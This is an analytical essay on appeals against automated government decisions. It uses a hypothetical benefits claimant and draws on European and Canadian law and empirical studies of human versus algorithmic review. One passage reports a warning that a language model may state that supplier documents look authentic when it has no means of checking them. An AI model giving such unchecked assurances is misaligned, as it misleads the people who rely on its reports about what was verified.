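But the German duty begins only when a person provides the facts, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that outside tax law the codes don't specify how to request a non-digital examination. The agency doesn't always have to ask for the facts, either. The social code lets it skip the hearing when it adjusts income-related benefits to changed circumstances, and its software would classify what it was doing to Jones as such an adjustment. She would have a right to have her facts considered, but she might not know that she needed to provide them.

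Germany also limits what agencies can automate. Under the general act, software alone may issue a decision only if a specific law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report only a few examples, such as broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration. Most legal scholars think a decision that breaks this rule is unlawful but not automatically void, so it usually stands until somebody challenges it. The tax and social codes are looser and allow full automation whenever an individual case gives no reason to involve an official.

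Bavaria's 2022 Digital Act dropped the ban on automating discretionary decisions, but it requires agencies that automate fully to offer advice and hearings offline, with contact details that are easy to find and always available. Jones would probably be better off under this law. The ban doesn't help her, because her case involves no discretion, but an official she can phone could look up the record while she waits.

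In German administrative law, an objection generally suspends a decision, but the exceptions cover most of the cases discussed here. A tax assessment remains payable despite an objection unless the tax office or a court suspends it, and an objection to the withdrawal of basic income support for jobseekers does not restart the payments.

### Six other designs

Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment, or if an official has already made that judgment. A person who doesn't get everything they asked for must also be able to request a free review. An authority that can't provide this review must leave the decision to a human. The ordinary duty to hear people before a decision still applies, with exceptions.

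France's data-protection act lets agencies make some decisions by algorithm alone, and such a decision is void unless it carries a notice saying so. But an agency may not decide an administrative appeal by automated processing alone. This rule addresses the concern of Lyons and colleagues that running the same program again would give the same result. It applies only to appeals, however, and France's general right to respond before an adverse decision doesn't cover most decisions by social security bodies.

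In Spain, the kind of objection determines whether a human inspector must review the case. Since 2021 the labour inspectorate has been able to issue automated infringement reports, which propose a fine based on data such as social security records. The employer has 15 working days to respond. If the response relies on facts that are not in the report, or argues that the report doesn't describe the facts adequately or that the employer couldn't mount a proper defence, the case goes to an inspector, who has to report on it. A purely legal objection need not involve an inspector. This rule directs scarce inspectors to the cases where the database is most likely to be wrong. It also favours employers who know how to word their objections, which a benefit claimant without a lawyer might not know how to do under a similar rule.

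In the Netherlands, the main hearing comes after the decision. A person normally has six weeks to object, and the agency must then usually invite them to a hearing and reconsider the whole decision. They can send further documents until ten days before the hearing. The objection doesn't suspend the decision unless a law provides for it, although a court can order a temporary halt. This hearing is more generous than most countries offer, but a claimant who needs money before the agency decides on the objection has to go to court to get it.

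British law has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 1998. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must usually ask for mandatory reconsideration within a month before appealing to a tribunal. The claimant can send new evidence at both stages, but the tribunal can't consider circumstances that arose after the original decision. A payslip that Jones finds later still counts if it shows what she earned at the time. Payments generally don't continue during the reconsideration, and the department has no statutory deadline for finishing it.

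Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels according to their potential impact. A human must make the final decision at the two higher levels, while software may decide alone at the two lower ones. Departments must tell people how to challenge a decision, but the directive leaves the rules on evidence and suspension to the law of each programme. Its trigger for human involvement is the only one here that doesn't depend on the individual case. People affected by higher-impact systems therefore get a human decision without having to ask, but a seriously mistaken decision in a low-impact programme gets no extra attention.

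| Decisions | What brings in a human | Is new evidence allowed? | Is the decision on hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German tax assessments | Text in the box, a risk flag or a random check | Yes, with the return or an objection | No, unless the tax office or a court suspends it |
| Finnish automated decisions | A free request for review | Yes | Sometimes, since the reviewing authority can halt it |
| French administrative decisions | An administrative appeal | Yes | Generally no |
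| Spanish automated labour fines | An objection on the facts | Yes | Yes, because the fine is still only a proposal |
| Dutch administrative decisions | An objection, usually with a hearing | Yes, until ten days before the hearing | Generally no |
| British benefits | A request for reconsideration | Yes | Generally no |
| Canadian federal decisions | The system's impact level | Depends on the programme | Depends on the programme |

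All of these countries give people some way to reach a human, and where the general rules deal with new evidence, they allow it. The countries differ much more in whether people bear the consequences of a decision while they contest it. Employers in Spain keep their money while they contest a fine, but British benefit claimants generally go without the disputed benefit. It is hard to justify this difference by need. The better explanation is that the law has traditionally treated taking money someone already has as a more serious intrusion than stopping a benefit.

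### Can a later review replace an early hearing?

The argument for relying on later review is stronger than Jones's case suggests. Many people whom a program flags are ineligible and have no objection or evidence to offer. Waiting until someone objects lets the agency spend its time on disputed cases. By the time of the review, the person also has a definite decision and a statement of reasons to respond to, and has had more time to find documents. Some people ignore official letters until a payment fails to arrive, so they would miss an early hearing anyway.

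For many decisions this is enough. If the tax office wrongly takes £50 too much from a well-paid engineer and returns it with interest in the autumn, the engineer has lost very little. Someone who doesn't have to pay a fine until their appeal is over also loses little. In a passage of the Mathews opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the Court observed that a claim to an earlier hearing rests on the idea that a later one can't provide full relief. This is almost the same test as the Dutch rule about completely undoing the harm, and it is a good one if agencies apply it honestly. A refund completely undoes an overcharge, but it can't undo an eviction or a month in which a family skipped meals.

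Speed matters nearly as much. New York's rules in 1970 required a hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within another twelve. Those limits might have been tolerable, but the Court noted a concession at oral argument that officials did not keep to them. In Mathews, the median wait was two months for a reconsideration, but a decision after a hearing took more than a year. An agency that defends late review usually describes the timetable in its rules, which can be shorter than the wait claimants actually face.

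The term "internal review" can also be misleading. If software stopped Jones's payments without asking her anything, the review is the first time that anyone considers her side. It is in effect her original hearing, held late and only because she asked for it. Abiri argues that people will accept algorithmic authority only if they can get a "credible second look", with impartial reviewers, published timelines and remedies that can correct rules as well as individual results. These are sensible requirements, but a "second look" implies that somebody has already considered the case.

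So a good later review can replace an early hearing if the decision is put on hold until the review ends, or if the person can wait without much hardship. People on means-tested benefits can't, so for them a later review is enough only if the decision is put on hold. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this solution in its footnote about continued payments, and American Medicaid rules still use a version of it. If a person asks for a hearing before a planned cut takes effect, coverage generally continues until the hearing is decided.

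Powell objected that everybody would then appeal, since they could keep receiving the money at no cost. Some people certainly would. But an agency can shorten the period of continued payments by deciding quickly, and it can reclaim the money from those who lose and can afford to repay. The threat of a debt may also deter some eligible people from appealing, which is a reason to settle as many cases as possible before anyone has to appeal. In Jones's case, the agency would need to send her a letter naming the employer, give her two or three weeks to reply, and have an official read her reply before the payment date.

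## How is a channel built so that it can change a decision?

An agency can invite replies and still never change a decision. Its letter may give people nothing they can answer, or their replies may go to someone who can't alter the record. This section follows the steps in roughly the order Susan Jones would meet them. In this version of the example, she works at a bakery, and the agency's program has added another woman's £2,400 to her £900. The letters, forms and dates are invented.

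### The notice

A useful first letter gives the figures, their sources, the rule and the planned result:

> Our records show that you earned £3,300 in May. Tax records list £900 from Hill Street Bakery and £2,400 from Northgate Logistics. The monthly limit is £1,500, so we plan to stop your payments on 14 July. If any of this is wrong or incomplete, please tell us by 7 July.

Naming Northgate Logistics reveals the mistake, but it also tells Jones something about a stranger's job, which is a real loss of privacy for the other woman. The agency can at least leave out her address and national insurance number.

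A much longer notice can be less useful. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. The interviewees imagined that their city suspected them of an illegal holiday rental. The scenario came from software Amsterdam had proposed, which would estimate the probability of an illegal rental after somebody reported an address. Officials would then decide whether to investigate. As of January 2024, the city had not put the software into use.

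Each interviewee read a mock letter from their city that gave a first warning and mentioned a fine of up to €21,750. They had six weeks to object by telephone. They then saw an information sheet describing the software's purpose, its data, the type of model and the features that had raised their score. The street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5) contributed the most.

All 21 people most wanted to know why the software had flagged them, and the list of features didn't satisfy them. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." No document can refute a feature such as a street code, but a homeowner could answer the claim that an advertisement for their flat appeared on a certain website in a certain week. They could produce a licence or point out that the photographs show the flat upstairs. A reason is probably specific enough if the person can think of something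 that would disprove it.

What else the interviewees wanted to know depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly didn't care how the software worked, because they couldn't see how they would use the information. People with some technical background wanted to know more about the data, so they could ask about bias and privacy. Those interested in the model and its development had mostly worked on fairness in AI. Almost everyone wanted the information to be short, clear and relevant to their own case, and one interviewee suggested putting the details at the end for anyone who wanted them.

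They generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party who understood both the law and the technology. They thought it would be more realistic to challenge the software itself as a group, since people with similar cases could spot a repeated error. Many disliked having to prove their innocence at all, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took. One person proposed something close to a provisional decision with a lasting correction. The city would discuss its reasons with people before issuing any warning, and would stop the software from flagging the same person again after a false alarm.

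All the interviewees had at least a bachelor's degree, and none had actually received the letter. A few said they wouldn't have bothered with the information sheet outside the interview. An agency should therefore put the important information in the letter and not rely on people to look up a case number on a website.

### Time to reply

If the letter arrives on 16 June, Jones has three weeks to reply, and the agency has another week to consider her reply before the payments are due to stop. Without that last week, she could reply on time and still lose her payments before anyone read her reply. If the agency needs longer, it should keep paying until it has decided.

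If Jones doesn't reply, the agency learns very little. She may accept the figures, but she may also be in hospital, or the letter may have gone to an old address. How much the agency relies on her silence should depend on how good its data is. If the tax record has her name, date of birth and national insurance number, it can reasonably stop the payments on 14 July. If only the name matches, it should check the record itself first. In either case it should reopen the decision if she later sends proof. Short deadlines do particular harm to some groups of claimants, but even after a generous deadline, her silence can only justify an interim decision, because it doesn't establish whose wages they are.

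### The form

The form should list every figure in the letter, with three possible answers beside each one.

| What Jones ticks | What she might write | What the agency has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "This fact is wrong" | "I have never worked for Northgate Logistics" | Whose wages they are |
| "A fact is missing" | "This is back pay from a job that ended in the spring" | Whether back pay should count |
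| "The rule does not fit my case" | "You used the limit for a single person, but I have two children" | Which limit applies |

Staff can settle the first of the three answers by checking a record, but the second and third require a judgment about the rules. If the form has only a single blank box, staff have to work out which kind of problem the person is reporting, and they may treat a claim about back pay as a general complaint.

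However, many people will tick the wrong box. If the agency has counted someone's back pay as ordinary wages, that person could reasonably say that a fact is wrong, that a fact is missing or that the rule doesn't fit. The form should let people tick more than one box and include "I'm not sure" as an option, and the agency should never reject a reply because of which boxes someone ticked.

### Evidence

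Jones's obvious evidence is a payslip or a letter from the bakery. Either would show that she earns £900 there, but neither would strictly rule out a second job at Northgate Logistics. To do that, she would have to prove a negative. The people in the holiday-rental interviews had the same difficulty. Some began to question the software itself only when they imagined that they had never rented out their home, because they couldn't see how to prove it.

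The agency can settle the matter much more easily than she can, by comparing the national insurance number on the tax record with hers or asking Northgate Logistics whether it employs her. The agency should do the checks that only it can do, and the form should ask her for evidence she can reasonably have. It should accept any of payslips, bank statements or a signed statement, because a claimant who is paid in cash may have only the statement.

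### Enough for a review and enough for a reversal

This division of labour makes sense only if the standard for starting a review (the triggering standard) is lower than the standard for reversing a decision (the overturn standard). Huang and Grote set the triggering standard at a serious possibility of error and base their account of contestability on it. What meets either standard depends on the setting. In Jones's case, the agency might have to find that the national insurance numbers differ to meet the overturn standard.

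The standard for triggering a check should be low because checks are cheap. Suppose a check costs £15 and a wrongful stop costs Jones £400 a month, as in the earlier calculation. Even if the agency counts only one month's loss, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 15/400, or about 4%. A plausible denial from someone called Susan Jones surely puts the chance above that. A reversal commits the agency to paying £400 every month, so it can reasonably ask for more evidence before reversing a decision.

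*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studied appeals by sellers whom Amazon had restricted. One reviewer makes an initial decision, and a second re-examines the rejected appeals. The second reviewer often reverses a rejection because of an extra check, such as verifying an invoice or consulting a supplier database, rather than better reasoning about the same papers.

Du and colleagues therefore built software with three possible outcomes: approve, reject, or request more information. A request has to name the missing check, for example by asking for the original invoice from a particular supplier. A language model working alone agreed with the human experts in 70.8% of test cases. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the software had to record the checks behind each conclusion and could ask for more information, and to 95.8% when it could also consult past cases. The test had fewer than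 30 cases, so one or two different answers would have changed these figures noticeably. In live use, the software's agreement with Amazon's reviewers reached 96.3%, but the reviewers may themselves be wrong about a seller.

The third outcome would also be valuable in a benefits office. "We still need a payslip for May" tells Jones what to send, whereas "We have rejected your objection because of insufficient evidence" leaves her to guess what was missing.

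### Why a counterfactual may not show a mistake

The agency could also tell Jones what would have changed the result: "Your payments would have continued if your income had been £1,500 or less." This would be true even if she really earned £3,300. It describes how the rule treats different incomes, so it can't show whether the agency has her income right. It helps her only because she already knows what she earns.

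As in the mortgage example, the agency might instead mention something unrelated to the error, such as an exemption for carers. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and no general procedure exists for picking the one that would expose an error. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem. An organisation that would prefer not to find its mistakes can pick a counterfactual that doesn't reveal them.

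Counterfactuals are better evidence when the complaint is that a decision depended on something it shouldn't have. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. If a better test score would have got him an interview, that supports his case, but he would still have to show that his illness caused the low score and was irrelevant to the work. A counterfactual such as "You would have got an interview if you had been white" might be enough by itself.

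Ruling out discrimination this way takes many tests. A model might give the same answer if only an applicant's race or only their sex changes, but a different one if both change. With two such features there are three combinations to try, and with five there are 31. People also may not know what to ask. Behm, for example, might never have thought to ask about the personality test. Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a case worker to help choose them.

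### A formal account of contestability

Freiesleben, Meding and König go further and ask what each kind of evidence can prove. Their main example is a loan. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. The bank can't observe *y* in advance, so it estimates the probability of repayment from features such as income, and lends if the probability is above a threshold *τ*. Freiesleben and colleagues compare three decisions:

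- *d\** = *y* is the decision the bank would make if it could see the future.
- *d*(*x*) is the decision that the applicant's true features *x* justify, which is to lend if P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) > *τ*.
- *d̂*(*x̃*) is the decision the bank actually makes, with an imperfect model and the features on file.

A decision is normatively contestable if *d̂*(*x̃*) differs from *d\**, and epistemically contestable if it differs from *d*(*x*). Suppose a bank lends only when the probability of repayment is above 80%. It will refuse everyone with a 75% chance of repaying, although three-quarters of them would have repaid. Refusing those three-quarters is normatively wrong, but the bank has applied its own standard correctly, so they can't contest the refusals on epistemic grounds.

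Applicants often have to rely on explanations of the model instead. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three kinds and prove that each can show only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case.

| What the applicant has | The most it can establish |
|---|---|
| A counterfactual in which a nearly identical applicant gets the loan | Some decision nearby is wrong |
| An Anchors explanation, which lists conditions that nearly guarantee the result | Some decision nearby is wrong |
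| A LIME explanation, which estimates whether each feature raises or lowers the score | Some probability nearby is wrong |
| Equally good models that disagree about the applicant | There is at least a certain chance that this decision is wrong |
| A corrected record that changes the result | This decision is wrong by the bank's own standard |
| A further fact that changes the result | This decision is wrong once the bank counts all the evidence |

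A counterfactual can suggest that a decision was wrong but cannot prove it. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 but would lend to someone who earns £30,100 and is otherwise identical. If two people this similar should get the same answer, one of the answers must be wrong, but the mistake may be the loan rather than the refusal. Similar people also don't always have to get the same answer. A bank has good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a benefits agency has to draw its income limit somewhere.

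Disagreement between models is stronger evidence. Developers make many arbitrary choices when training a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose that 70% of such models would refuse an applicant and 30% would accept her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30% of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

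Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as a possible ground for reversal. It seems better suited to triggering a review, because a 30% chance of error is a good reason to look again but doesn't show that she would repay. It doesn't help Jones, whose agency applies a fixed limit. Jones needs a corrected record, which is much stronger evidence.

In the earlier paper *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) propose that organisations use a precise, formal language to write down the rules their software must obey. An objection then triggers a check of whether the software obeyed the rules in that case. Their example is Lufthansa's ticket pricing, which a German regulator investigated after fares rose when a competitor went bankrupt. One possible rule is that the airline must sell out its cheaper seats before it offers more expensive ones.

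Whether this would help Jones depends on the rules the agency wrote down. If they covered only the arithmetic and the income limit, the check would find nothing wrong, since £3,300 is more than £1,500. It would find the mistake if the agency had also written that wages count only when the name, date of birth and national insurance number all match. Having to write that rule might also lead somebody to notice that the program doesn't follow it.

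### The routing rule

When Jones's reply arrives, the agency has to decide whether software can deal with it or a person must. A simple rule could look like this:

```
when a reply arrives before the stop date:
    keep paying
    for each point in the reply:
        if it disputes a fact on file
           and an independent record confirms the correction:
            correct the fact
        else:
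            add the point to the official's list

    apply the rule again to the corrected facts
    if the result is "pay":
        cancel the stop
    else:
        send the case and the list to an official, who can
            cancel the stop,
            confirm the stop, or
            ask for a named document and set a new date

    answer every point in the reply
```

The software can cancel a stop but can't confirm one. If it wrongly cancelled a stop, the agency would lose some money that it may be able to recover, but if it wrongly confirmed one, Jones would lose her rent money. So a person looks at every case in which the claimant would lose, and staff don't spend time on cases that a second record has already settled.

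If Jones writes that the Northgate wages aren't hers, the program compares the national insurance numbers, finds that they differ and removes the £2,400. It then applies the limit to £900 and cancels the stop, perhaps within seconds. An agency that can compare the numbers after an objection should have compared them before writing to her. The automatic route is more useful when the second record is new, for instance because an employer has since corrected its payroll return.

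Claims about back pay or the wrong limit go to an official. If Jones denies working for Northgate Logistics and the tax record has no national insurance number to compare, the case also goes to an official, who must telephone the company. The choice of official and the official's independence matter a great deal, but they don't change the rule.

Reapplying a fixed income limit is straightforward. Reapplying a model that the agency retrains every few months is harder, because a new result could come from the corrected fact or from the new model. Stewart argues that organisations should test a contested decision on the version of the model that made it, and that the law should count a failure to keep the evidence against them. Aler Tubella and colleagues also want organisations to record the inputs and keep old versions. Without these, the agency can't tell whether its original decision was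 a mistake, which Jones may need to know to claim missed payments.

### The answer

The agency should answer each point that could change the result. It might write to Jones: "You told us that you have never worked for Northgate Logistics. We compared the national insurance number on that record with yours. They are different, so we have removed the £2,400." It doesn't have to debate her opinion of the government.

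Many organisations don't build a channel that can change a decision. Lyons and colleagues describe a study by Sarah Myers West of social media users, 230 of whom had appealed after a platform removed their content. These users had difficulty with the process, and some complained that the platform never responded or resolved the matter.

A duty to answer also makes it harder for staff to ignore what people send. An official has to look at two numbers to write truthfully that they differ, but anyone can write "we have carefully considered your evidence" without opening the attachment. Language models make this problem worse. Du and colleagues warn that a model may generate a statement that a supplier's documents appear authentic when it has no means of checking them. The answer should therefore name the check performed and the record examined, so that Jones can tell what the agency did.

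### Correcting the source and similar cases

Cancelling the stop fixes the problem for July, but the program may repeat the match in August. The mistake is in the link between the other Susan Jones's tax record and the wrong claim, so the agency has to delete the link and store a note that these are two different people. The program must check that note before every later match. Correcting the tax record wouldn't prevent another match, because the other Susan Jones did earn £2,400. If the agency has passed the £3,300 figure to another office, it has to tell that office about the mistake too.

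Other claimants probably have the same problem. Once the agency knows it matched Jones on her name alone, it can search for all other claims matched that way and check them without waiting for objections. This would most help people who never reply to letters.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls a correction local if it changes one case and global if it changes the shared reasoning behind many. In the paper's software, a language model reads policy documents and extracts arguments for and against each option. Each argument has a strength between 0 and 1 and a condition for applying. A fixed formula combines the strengths.

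A benefits agency could use the method to decide whether to stop someone's payments. The option "stop the payments" starts at 0.5. The argument "recorded income is above the limit" supports it with a strength of 0.9, which moves it 90% of the way from 0.5 to 1, to 0.95. After Jones's objection, the agency adds an opposing argument, "the match rests on a name alone", with a strength of 0.95. The opposing side is now stronger by 0.05, so the formula lowers the starting value by 5%, to 0.475. If the agency stops payments only above 0.5, it will keep paying Jones and everyone else whose match rests on a name alone.

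In a case study on treatment choices for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, Dejl and colleagues found that a correction prompted by one patient's case substantially improved their software's recommendations overall. A bad correction could spread just as widely, so the agency should require more proof for a change to the shared rule than for a change to one file. It could first run the new rule on old cases to see which results change. Jones's agency doesn't need any of this, since it can require a second identifier for every match.

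### False and strategic submissions

Some people will use an open channel to lie. Somebody who earns £3,000 a month could deny that the wages are theirs and upload a forged payslip. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly set this problem aside by assuming that both sides want a correct decision, though they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial.

An agency could protect itself by refusing any evidence that is easy to fake, but honest claimants would then lose their best means of correcting mistakes. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, analyse the alternative, which is to accept such evidence and check some of it. In their model, people compare what they would gain from a successful fake with what they would lose if caught. Faking stops being worthwhile when

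*p*Δ ≥ *D*

where *p* is the probability of detection, Δ is the difference between succeeding and being caught, and *D* is the gain from a successful fake compared with the person's best honest alternative.

Suppose a forged payslip would bring in £1,200 over three months and takes £100 worth of effort to make, and the forger has no honest way to qualify. Then *D* is £1,100. With a £1,000 penalty, Δ is £2,200, because a forger who is caught doesn't get the £1,200 and has to pay the penalty. The agency has to catch half of all forgeries to deter this person. With a higher penalty, it could deter them by catching fewer.

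Checks will also flag some honest people as forgers. Suppose the agency is always 2% as likely to accuse an honest claimant as it is to catch a forger.

| Penalty | Forgeries the agency must catch | Wrongful accusations per 10,000 honest claimants | Loss to each person wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 183 | £1,200 |
| £1,000 | 50% | 100 | £2,200 |
| £4,300 | 20% | 40 | £5,500 |

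All three policies deter the forger equally, and under each, honest claimants lose about £220,000 in total. But with the highest penalty, 40 people lose £5,500 each, and a loss that size can make someone lose their home. If large losses do disproportionate harm, as Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume, frequent checks with mild penalties are better for honest claimants. Frequent checks also cost more to run, so the best policy is somewhere between the extremes.

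Once checks are frequent enough to deter forgery, further checks catch no forgers and only produce more false accusations. In practice, people differ in what they stand to gain or lose, so no single rate of checking deters everyone. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the best policy may then tolerate some cheating. The model also depends on people knowing how likely they are to be caught. Most claimants don't know this, so the agency would have to publish its checking policy to get the full effect.

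The best way to check income is usually to ask whoever paid it. Forged payslips are easy to make and hard to spot, but a forger can't easily get a real employer to confirm one. If the agency asks the employer about nearly every disputed payslip, it hardly needs a penalty, as the first row of the table shows. Any penalty should apply only to deliberate forgery. If people risked a fine whenever an objection failed, Jones might decide not to mention the other woman's wages.

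Some people will object only to gain time, as Powell feared. The agency can limit this by allowing one pause for each decision. If it takes two weeks to deal with an objection about a £400 monthly benefit, a baseless objection gains only about £200. People could also use tools for testing a model to find out which false answers would work. Stewart proposes a limit of 50 tests per decision, and would allow a changed result to be a ground for appeal but never to reverse the decision automatically. Organisations can cheat too, for instance by making the software behave better in the testing tool than in real decisions, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced tests.

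A channel may make people more honest, as the right to appeal did in *School Choice with Appeals*. Appeals there were less well targeted when they were decided partly by chance than when they faced a strict standard of review. The same probably applies to benefits, because people without a case have much less to gain from objecting when objections succeed only if the facts support them than when they succeed more or less at random.

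The agency shouldn't have full control over the penalty. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers the harshest penalty it can impose and as few checks as possible. A benefits agency under pressure to cut staff has much the same incentive, so a legislature should cap the penalty.

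## Who should review the objection?

Under the routing rule, software may cancel a planned stop to Susan Jones's payments, but only an official may confirm one. The official could be the clerk who approved the stop, a colleague of that clerk or somebody outside the agency. The agency could also have a second program review what she sends instead of an official. People mostly want a human reviewer, but the evidence on how well humans do the job is less favorable.

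### What people choose

Researchers often study such preferences with a conjoint experiment. Participants choose repeatedly between two invented procedures whose features vary at random, and the researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Participants don't have to say how much they care about speed or a human reviewer, which most people would find hard to judge.

*What's the Appeal?* (Lyons and three colleagues, 2022) used this method to vary who conducted a review, how it worked and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. However, Wang and colleagues report that rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to who conducted it. That seems sensible. If a program will accept Jones's payslips and answer by Friday, she may well prefer it to a person who will reread the old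 file next month.

Wang and colleagues ran their own conjoint experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the system in each pair that they would rather be evaluated by. The table shows how much each feature of a system changed the probability that a participant would choose it.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
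| AI suggests, a human decides | AI decides alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens first, a human decides among those who pass | AI decides alone | +0.257 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | No re-review | +0.156 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | No option | +0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation | No explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | No audit | +0.068 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 30% wrongly rejected | +0.285 |

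Participants chose 57.9% of the systems that offered a re-review and 42.3% of those that didn't, a difference of 0.156. Taking the first two rows together, human involvement added 0.272 to a system's probability of being chosen, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

The figure of 0.272 is the value of having a human take the first decision, not of having a human review the appeal. The appeal in this experiment always went to a human, so the results don't show how people would feel about an appeal to software. They do suggest that having a human at one stage doesn't replace having one at the other. Participants valued the appeal slightly more, by 0.025, when a human had taken the first decision, although this difference was not significant in a second type of statistical model.

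The result in the first two rows is more worrying. If software screens the applicants first, the human never sees the people it rejects and can't reverse those rejections. Yet participants preferred the other arrangement by only 0.030, and the gap did not grow when the software made more mistakes. They seem to have cared a great deal that a human would decide, but very little whether that human would see their application.

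### Do people want appeals because software makes mistakes?

If people want an appeal in order to correct mistakes, they should value it more when mistakes are common. Wang and colleagues tested this by randomly setting the share of qualified applicants whom each system wrongly rejected at 10%, 20% or 30%. The value of an appeal was only 0.001 higher at 30% than at 10%.

Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test to check that any change was negligible, rather than merely undetected. Before examining the data, they chose 0.05 in either direction as the largest change they would still call negligible. They then tried to reject both a true change of 0.05 or more and one of −0.05 or less. Each test had a 5% risk of error, so passing both is equivalent to having a 90% confidence interval entirely between the two limits. For the appeal, the interval ran from −0.020 to 0.022, which would have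 passed even with limits of 0.03 in either direction.

The option of a human from the start and the bias audit also matched the error-correction prediction that their value would rise with errors. The value of human involvement instead fell by 0.046 as errors rose. This fall was not significant in the second type of model, and Wang and colleagues don't interpret it.

By a rough calculation, the simplest error-correction account fits badly. Reducing wrongful rejections by one percentage point had an effect of about 0.014, so an appeal that reversed every wrongful rejection should have an effect of about 0.14 in the best system and 0.43 in the worst. The observed effect of an appeal was about 0.15 in both, as if people expected it to fix every mistake in the best system but only a third of them in the worst. Wang and colleagues caution that such effects are not exchange rates, so these figures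 are only a guide.

The experiment can't establish that people value appeals for their own sake. Participants read that re-review was available, but not how often it succeeded. Wang and colleagues point out that participants may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes, which would offset the greater need for appeals. Participants may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested.

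Self-interest could also explain the flat result, because an appeal gives an applicant another chance at the job even if the rejection was correct. Someone who thinks they have a one-in-five chance of persuading a recruiter has reason to want an appeal at any error rate, whether or not they care about respect or dignity. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to tell participants how often appeals succeed for qualified and for unqualified applicants.

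The choices were also hypothetical, and appealing took no time or money. Real applicants who had to wait six weeks for an answer might value appeals less.

### Why people prefer a human

In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) propose that people want control over a review because it improves their chances of a favourable outcome, and that they see humans as easier to influence than algorithms. In an online study, people who wanted more control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Participants also thought it important to interact with a reviewer, both to influence the reviewer and to make sure the reviewer understood them.

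This supports the theory, but desire for control is a personality trait, so researchers cannot randomly assign it. People who score highly on it may differ in other ways, such as being more confident in their ability to argue.

The theory also leaves open whether reviewers should be easy to influence. Jones wants a reviewer who responds to a payslip, but another claimant may want one who responds to tears or a confident manner. The second reviewer will pay some ineligible people and refuse some eligible people who write badly. An agency should try to keep its reviewers responsive to evidence and limit the influence of how claimants present themselves, even if claimants would welcome both.

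Eight of the 21 holiday-rental hosts in the earlier interviews wanted a human partly because they expected civil servants to catch the software's errors, according to *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025). One said somebody should check because a home might have an old licence and databases go out of date. Six thought software couldn't take account of context or let people argue their case.

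Yurrita and colleagues then tested these impressions in an experiment with 223 people. Everyone read about a city that used AI to find illegal holiday rentals. In one version the AI decided by itself whether to send a warning, and in the other a civil servant evaluated its output and made the decision.

Participants rated the city's decision-maker as much more able when it included a civil servant than when it was an AI alone. This difference explained about a third of the variation in their ability ratings. They also rated it higher on integrity and on benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the person concerned. But even with a civil servant, the average benevolence rating was −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone, which suggests that participants still tended to doubt the city's goodwill.

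Having a civil servant review the objection also raised fairness ratings by about 1.25 points. Separate mediation analyses attributed 1.40 points to perceived ability and 1.23 to perceived integrity. These add up to more than twice the total effect, so they must largely overlap. The earlier doubts about mediation also apply here.

These results are much more positive than those of the loan experiment with Kim, where an employee who checked uncertain cases made no detectable difference to fairness. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the human's role explains the difference. Kim's bank employee supervised software that made the decisions, whereas the civil servant made the decisions with advice from software. Wang and colleagues explain their own results similarly. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the setting and the questions, so this is only a plausible hypothesis. If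 it is right, an agency gains little goodwill by adding a supervisor whom claimants never meet.

Some people prefer an algorithm to a human decision-maker. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a survey in which participants chose an algorithm 52.2% of the time, and their choice depended on how it performed. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) found that 66% of participants preferred algorithmic recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate the decision completely.

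But these people were choosing who should decide, and no program had just refused them anything. Jones has more reason to be wary of a second program. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that people dislike algorithms as such, and claimants might accept a software reviewer with a good record.

### How well humans review decisions

Reviewers can fail by accepting a wrong decision or by overturning a right one. Researchers have found both.

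The better-known problem is that reviewers accept wrong decisions. In a study by Sele and Chugunova, participants could sometimes adjust a recommendation before it took effect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites the study's finding that people were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate, which is when a reviewer is most useful. In a later summary, Sele and Chugunova write that having a human in the loop is not a complete solution.

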